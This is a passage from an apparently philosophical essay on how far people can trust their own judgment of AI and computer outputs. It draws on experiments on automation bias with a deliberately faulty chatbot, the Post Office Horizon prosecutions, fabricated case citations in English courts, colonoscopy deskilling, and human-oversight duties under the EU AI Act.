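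The study had no group that worked alone in all three rounds, so practice may have caused some of the change. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI system became less confident, so the system wasn't just raising everyone's confidence. But people who give unusually high ratings once tend to give more ordinary ones later anyway. The task also carried little risk, and the system was a simple classifier that showed a percentage. A chatbot that expresses confidence in words might have a different effect.

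### Overrating one's own performance

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), the participants scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom used AI. The researchers promised participants extra money for accurate self-assessment. Most of the AI users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per problem. If they mostly took its first answer, then their estimates of their own scores were largely estimates of how often ChatGPT was right. They may have overestimated ChatGPT as much as themselves.

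People who do worst on a test usually overrate themselves the most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports that this pattern flattened when people used AI. Perhaps weaker and stronger participants were overrating similar answers, since they all got them from the same model.

In a commentary on the research, Renstrom (2026) notes that people with more technical knowledge of AI tended to be more confident about their performance but less accurate in judging it. This is a problem for the strong reading in practice, because someone asked why she thinks she is a good judge of a chatbot might cite her technical knowledge. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse at assessing themselves.

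### Following a faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled when the AI was wrong. Their three main experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

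Some participants worked alone. Others could consult or ignore a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It had secret instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those working alone got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71 percent right when it was set to be accurate and 32 percent when it was set to be faulty. The chatbot group's scores include puzzles on which they never opened it.

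The next table shows how often participants who consulted the chatbot followed its answer. The last column is the first rate divided by the second, which is the probability model's measure of discrimination.

| Condition | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.2 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.1 |
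| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.9 |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.1 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.6 |

None of these ratios is close to the pharmacist's ratio of three. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selective people were, so the ratio below one in the third row doesn't show that hurried people preferred wrong answers.

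Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator. Across all their data, participants who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 73 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, but some participants may have checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Others would probably have made the same mistake without the chatbot, since more than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong. The difference in accuracy between people working alone and people with a faulty chatbot, about 14 percentage points in the first experiment, is better evidence that the chatbot caused mistakes.

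It would also be unfair to call all of these people gullible. They didn't know the researchers had told the chatbot to give wrong answers, and most had probably found that chatbots handle short puzzles well. Many may have had no undefeated reason to doubt either the chatbot or their own judgment of it, which is all the middle reading requires.

The chatbot also made people feel surer of themselves. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77 percent among those who could use it and 65 percent among those who couldn't. When the chatbot was faulty on half of the puzzles, people with access to it got about 51 percent right, roughly 5 points more than those working alone, but were 12 points more confident. Their confidence didn't reliably fall as the number of faulty answers rose.

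In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after each puzzle. Average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was accurate or faulty, so it gave people little warning that the chatbot had gone wrong. Confidence was still a weak sign of a correct answer, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22 percent greater odds of being right.

### Bonuses and feedback

Some participants in the third experiment earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious.

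Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. This matters for the philosophical question because a bonus only gives people a reason to try harder, while learning that they accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot gives them a reason to doubt both the chatbot and their own decision to believe it. Effort probably explains part of the improvement, because the same treatment raised accuracy from 42 to 64 percent on a puzzle attempted without the chatbot.

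Even with the bonus and the feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers. On the middle reading, those who had just seen the chatbot fail should have been more careful. But there were only seven puzzles, and participants must have received some of the wrong answers before they had seen the chatbot fail.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow them. Shaw and Nave mention people's beliefs about their own reasoning ability as another likely influence but didn't measure those beliefs beforehand. Their experiments show that access to a chatbot can raise confidence, but not whether people who already trust their own reasoning are less likely to follow its wrong answers.

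Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that the research shows AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The research used seven trick questions, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Shaw and Nave call for studies of other kinds of reasoning, and of people who use AI repeatedly in ordinary life and can learn from its mistakes.

### Confidence in doing and confidence in judging

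One survey did measure confidence in judging the source. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people who used it at least once a week. For each example, people rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate its output. They also said whether they had thought critically, which they generally understood as making sure the work was good.

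They reported critical thinking in about 59 percent of the examples. Lee and colleagues estimated how each kind of confidence was related to these reports, holding the others fixed. Converting their coefficients into odds gives the following results for each extra point on the scale:

- **Confidence in doing the task oneself:** the odds of reporting critical thinking were about 30 percent higher.
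- **Confidence in evaluating the AI's output:** the odds were about 36 percent higher.
- **Confidence in the AI:** the odds were about half as high.

The first two results are statistically much weaker than the third, but they still suggest that confidence in one's ability to do a task is separate from confidence in one's ability to judge an answer, and that both are associated with more checking. This is a point in favor of self-trust, at least if the confidence is deserved. For example, a pharmacist who thinks she can assess a program's answers may be more inclined to do so.

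In their written explanations, 58 of the 319 people described obstacles to checking an answer, such as not knowing enough about the subject. Some doubted that they could do the task themselves, so they accepted the AI's output by default. That is understandable, but doubting one's own ability is not a reason to think that the AI is right.

A person may also check carefully without having a view of her own judgment. One participant used ChatGPT to help write documents for a pharmacist's professional development record. She double-checked the entry because someone would review it, and said she might otherwise "have to face suspension". She seems to have been thinking about the consequences of a mistake rather than how well she judged chatbots.

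Lee and colleagues say that their survey doesn't establish what causes what. Confidence might lead people to think more critically, or people who often check AI output might become confident that they can. Participants also described their own thinking from memory, and some confused making less effort in general with making less effort to think critically. The researchers didn't test whether the checking caught any errors, or whether people who felt able to evaluate an answer could do so.

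Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones, but the confidence question they asked was how well people would answer the questions on their own. In their survey, Lee and colleagues did ask people how well they could evaluate AI output, but didn't measure that ability. To test the belief that the strong reading requires, researchers would have to ask people how well they judge a machine's answers and then measure how well they actually do it.

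### Too much reliance and too little

Studies differ on which mistake overconfident people make. *Knowing About Knowing* (He 2023) reports an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI system. They resemble the overconfident trainee in the probability model, who overruled a better program. But people in Shaw and Nave's experiments were more confident when they had a chatbot, and usually followed it even when it was wrong.

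The conflict may arise partly because people were confident about different things. Someone who is sure of an answer she worked out herself has a reason to reject a different one. Someone who has just taken an answer from a chatbot may also be sure of it, but largely because she trusts the chatbot. The comparison that Lee and Moray described would account for both cases, since people who overrate themselves reject too many of the machine's answers and those who overrate the machine accept too many.

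Findings on general trust in AI also differ. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more in general were more likely to follow its wrong answers, but in the survey there was no detectable link between general trust and critical thinking. Lee and colleagues suggest that their question about confidence in the AI for each task had already captured the effect of general trust. This confidence can differ from general trust, as when someone who trusts AI in general doesn't trust it to find a legal case.

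Making people more or less sure of themselves may not help much. In Li and colleagues' experiment, when participants were overconfident, they rejected more of the system's right answers and adopted fewer of its wrong ones. Their confidence seems related to how readily they accepted answers, but not much to how well they picked out the right ones.

### Learning about one's own judgment

Someone who reads these studies learns something about herself, or at least about people like her. She is a little like the pilot who learns that people at her altitude make mistakes without noticing. Whether she has the same reason as the pilot to doubt her own judgment depends on how closely she resembles the participants.

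A patient who asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together is much like the participants in these experiments. He probably can't answer the question himself, and a long explanation may impress him whether or not it is right. On the middle reading, he should stop treating how convincing an answer sounds as good evidence that it is correct. He need not reject the answer, because the chatbot may be right far more often on such questions than the old models in these experiments were. If he has good evidence that it is, he can rely on its record. Otherwise, he can ask the pharmacist.

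The pharmacist has less reason to doubt herself, because she knows more about medicines than the participants knew about physics or trivia. But the experiments give her no evidence that she judges programs well, and they suggest that her feeling of confidence would be weak evidence of this. To meet the strong reading, she would still need something like a record of how her past judgments turned out.

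The laboratory participants who received feedback had this kind of information within seconds. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong "yes" may not find out for weeks, or may never find out if the patient goes to a different hospital.

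## Evidence from hospitals, courts and publishing

In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. The following year, the Post Office began prosecuting people based on Horizon's figures, some of which were wrong. No court found the system unreliable until 2019.

Most of the accused were sub-postmasters, who run local post offices and are responsible for the money in them. If Horizon showed that a branch should hold £20,000 but the safe held only £15,000, the sub-postmaster had to explain the missing £5,000 or pay it back. Many of these shortfalls existed only in the software. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 wrongful convictions between 2000 and 2015.

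### The presumption that a computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Computer evidence*, guidance from the workplace safety regulator HSE, traces this to a Latin maxim that courts should presume people have done things correctly. It adds that when a device records information that hasn't passed through a human mind, as a breathalyser does, the record is "real evidence". The law therefore treats it as an instrument's reading, not as testimony. Nobody can cross-examine a printout, so much depends on what the court assumes about the machine that produced it.

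The law was once much stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer's statement as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Post Office had argued for the change. According to Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall thinks the Commission relied on two false beliefs: that most computer errors are apparent to the operator, and that most result from what the operator typed.

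The presumption gives courts much the same permission that non-reductionists give hearers, which is to believe a source unless a defeater turns up. This is sensible only where defeaters tend to turn up. A sub-postmaster looking at a Horizon balance saw an ordinary total, and the only sign of a fault was that the money wasn't there. Anyone who shared the second belief counted even the missing money against her, because she had typed in the figures.

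### Who had to prove what

The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but the presumption let it rely on Horizon's figure without first proving that the figure was right. A defendant who disputed the figure needed evidence about the software. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that people are unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. According to evidence given to the public inquiry, the Post Office knew of faults that a sub-postmaster couldn't have seen and didn't disclose them to the people it was prosecuting.

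The High Court finally examined the software in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil claim by about 550 sub-postmasters. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts remotely. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. In April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had effectively tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to quash the remaining convictions.

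A system can be very reliable overall and still be poor evidence in cases like these. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause 12 real ones, half of the people under suspicion are innocent, even though the software handles 99.99 percent of accounts correctly. The presumption concerns whether computers usually work, but a jury needed to know how often the shortfalls Horizon reported were real.

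The courts also had a second source, the sub-postmaster, who said she hadn't taken the money. On Burge's view or Reid's, her word deserved some default trust too, and a conflict between two such sources is a reason to look into both. But the law presumed only the computer was accurate. Hundreds of people who mostly didn't know one another were making the same complaint. Their complaints would have been strong evidence against Horizon if one court had heard them together, but each criminal court heard one defendant at a time.

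A defender of the strong reading could say that judges and juries should not have accepted Horizon's figures, because they had no justified belief in their own ability to judge accounting software. That is true, but the same reasoning would rule out the phone records and breathalyser results that courts accept every day. The middle reading identifies the people at fault more precisely. Post Office staff who knew about the bugs had an undefeated reason to doubt their own assurances that Horizon was sound. Most jurors had no such reason, because the Post Office had concealed the bugs from them.

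Some judges did hear a reason for doubt. Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* reports a House of Lords debate in which Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, described June Tooby, a postmistress from County Durham who defended herself in court. Her case involved Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. On his account, she told the judge that the computer was wrong and explained why, which gave him a possible defeater, but he dismissed it out of hand.

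We can't use the 700 convictions to estimate how often computer evidence misleads courts, because nobody has counted the trials in which it was correct. The figure also excludes anyone whose conviction depends on an undiscovered fault.

### A review without a result

In January 2025 the government began to reconsider the presumption through a Ministry of Justice call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed that April. By February 2026 the government had announced no decision, so Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that its repeal had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases.

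Baroness Levitt, the justice minister who replied, accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants" but objected to the breadth of the proposal. Criminal courts use text messages, doctors' records and police computer records every day, and she feared that requiring proof that every machine was working could bring the courts to a standstill. She saw a better case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence. Baroness Kidron had already asked how computer evidence could stay above the law if it was going to be everywhere.

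In March, Chakrabarti returned with a narrower amendment. It would have removed the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court found reliable. She withdrew it, and the minister seemed determined to address the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House what the minister had written to him about other countries. According to the minister, France requires parties to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on them, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Hansard reports that Arbuthnot observed that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. This weakens the minister's objection, although courts may apply a strict rule much more loosely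 in daily practice.

The rule changes have been slow and modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* mention "potentially severe consequences" if parties had to establish in every case that a computer was working correctly. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* describes the changes as rules to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions.

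Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 sets one of those conditions. When a machine's statement depends on information a person supplied, the party using it must prove that the information was accurate. A branch account depends partly on such information, since clerks enter the transactions and the software does the sums. But proof that a clerk typed the right figures wouldn't reveal a fault in the sums. Section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

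Even these changes are not yet in the rules. The committee made the Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026 in June, and most of them took effect on 5 October, but they don't change the part on hearsay. The bill became law without Chakrabarti's amendment, so the courts still start from the presumption nearly two years after the call for evidence opened.

Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. Capture was in use in the 1990s, when the section was still in force, and people were also convicted on its figures. The first of those cases was heading to the Court of Appeal in March 2026. Hansard records Beamish's complaint that the Post Office was opposing the appeal even though the government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims. In a press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate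 failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. It says that no change to the presumption could protect against a party that misleads the court.

That is a fair point, but the presumption made concealment much easier. Under section 69, somebody would have had to tell the court that Horizon was working, and the defence could have questioned that person. This would have closed the testimony gap, at least formally, because a person would have been accountable for the output.

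For years, sub-postmasters were held responsible for Horizon's errors. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the solicitors' regulator has brought a case against the Post Office's former general counsel over her failure to give oral evidence to the public inquiry, not over the prosecutions themselves. The Metropolitan Police is also leading a criminal investigation.

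### Citations to cases that don't exist

English judges treat chatbots very differently. In June 2025, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court considered two claims in which lawyers had cited invented cases. In a homelessness claim against a London council, the barrister's written argument relied on five judgments that did not exist. In a claim for tens of millions of pounds against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had found the cases with AI tools, and his solicitor had used them without checking. The court thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

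The court said that freely available chatbots cannot do reliable legal research, because they can give coherent and confident answers that are untrue. It therefore concluded that lawyers who use AI for research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them to advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, which the court compared to relying on a trainee's work.

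A trainee, unlike a chatbot, can explain where she found a case and take the blame for inventing one. This difference hardly matters to the court, because the lawyer who signs the document is responsible for it either way. The lawyer only needs to look up each case and read it. This tests the answer directly, so she doesn't have to rely on her sense of when a chatbot has invented a case, or judge how reliable that sense is. A sub-postmaster had no comparable way to look up what Horizon had done.

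The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training and supervision. She had denied using AI to find the cases, but the court did not accept her explanation. The judges also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, so they saw the duty as extending beyond individual lawyers.

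Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It contained more than 500 decisions by November 2025. When he began that spring, he found a few cases a month, but by autumn he was often receiving a few a day.

The count shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and people representing themselves have used AI to prepare. Five hundred cases would be 1 percent of 50,000 such documents, but only 0.01 percent of five million. The database also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those that lawyers removed before filing. It may be growing rapidly because people use chatbots more, because opponents now know to check, or because judges are more willing to write about what they find.

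### Colonoscopies without the AI

A doctor's ability to check a machine may fade as she uses it, unlike a lawyer's skill at looking up a case, which doesn't depend on a chatbot. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. The doctor decides whether each marked area is really a growth and must also spot anything the system has missed.

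Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system, and published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those performed without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is quite uncertain.

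The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the system and were paying less attention without it. Other explanations are possible, because the researchers could not control what else changed between the two periods. Lost skill alone does not easily explain why, in the second period, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the 734 patients examined with AI, which is also lower than the 28.4 percent they found before they had it. The centres were also much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, could account for some of the fall. The study covers four centres over a few months, so it cannot show how common the effect is elsewhere.

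If the effect is real, it matters for the dispute about self-trust because the doctor uses much the same skill to find a growth and to notice that the machine has missed one. As that skill weakens, her ability to judge the machine may weaken too. She is unlikely to notice this while the machine is running, because it finds many of the growths she would have missed. The study recorded what doctors found on their own but didn't test how well they caught the machine's errors.

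It also creates a problem for anyone who relies on a record of past judgments to satisfy the strong reading. A doctor might have had excellent evidence in 2021 that she was a good judge of what the camera showed. By the following spring, that evidence could have been out of date, even though she had done nothing that would make her doubt it. On the middle reading, she could keep relying on her judgment until she learned of results like these. She would then have a reason for doubt, which she could address by occasionally working without the system and comparing her detection rate with her old one.

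### Explaining a paper on video

The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules for the 2027 conference require each submission to come with a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and no author may submit more than five.

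The video rule requires a person who can say why the argument is supposed to work and who will look foolish if it doesn't. This may help reviewers with limited time decide which papers deserve a closer look, but the video doesn't show that a theorem is true. An author can clearly and sincerely explain a proof that contains a mistake, and a computer-checked proof can be correct even if no one can explain it.

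The rule also gives authors a test of their own judgment. An author who thinks she understands an AI system's proof may discover that she doesn't when she tries to explain the third step aloud. Her attempt to explain it is better evidence than her feeling of understanding, since the laboratory experiments found such feelings to be a poor guide. But an author could instead read out a script that a chatbot wrote. The rules have not discouraged people from submitting. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, far more than either of the two previous conferences received.

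### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, policing and medicine. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard the output or stop the system. Overseers must also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

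Under the Act's original text, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026 to most of the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may not be when a particular hospital has to comply.

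None of these duties requires the overseer to believe that she is a good judge of the system. Her employer has to decide whether she is competent, much as Sparrow and Flenady leave a person's peers to decide whether her judgment is good enough to vouch for a machine. Keeping automation bias in mind even requires some self-doubt. Awareness of the bias will do little good by itself, because a person can know that people rely too much on machines and still not know which of today's answers to reject. She also needs the authority to reject an answer, time to look into it, and access to the records that would show whether she was right, all of which the sub-postmasters lacked.
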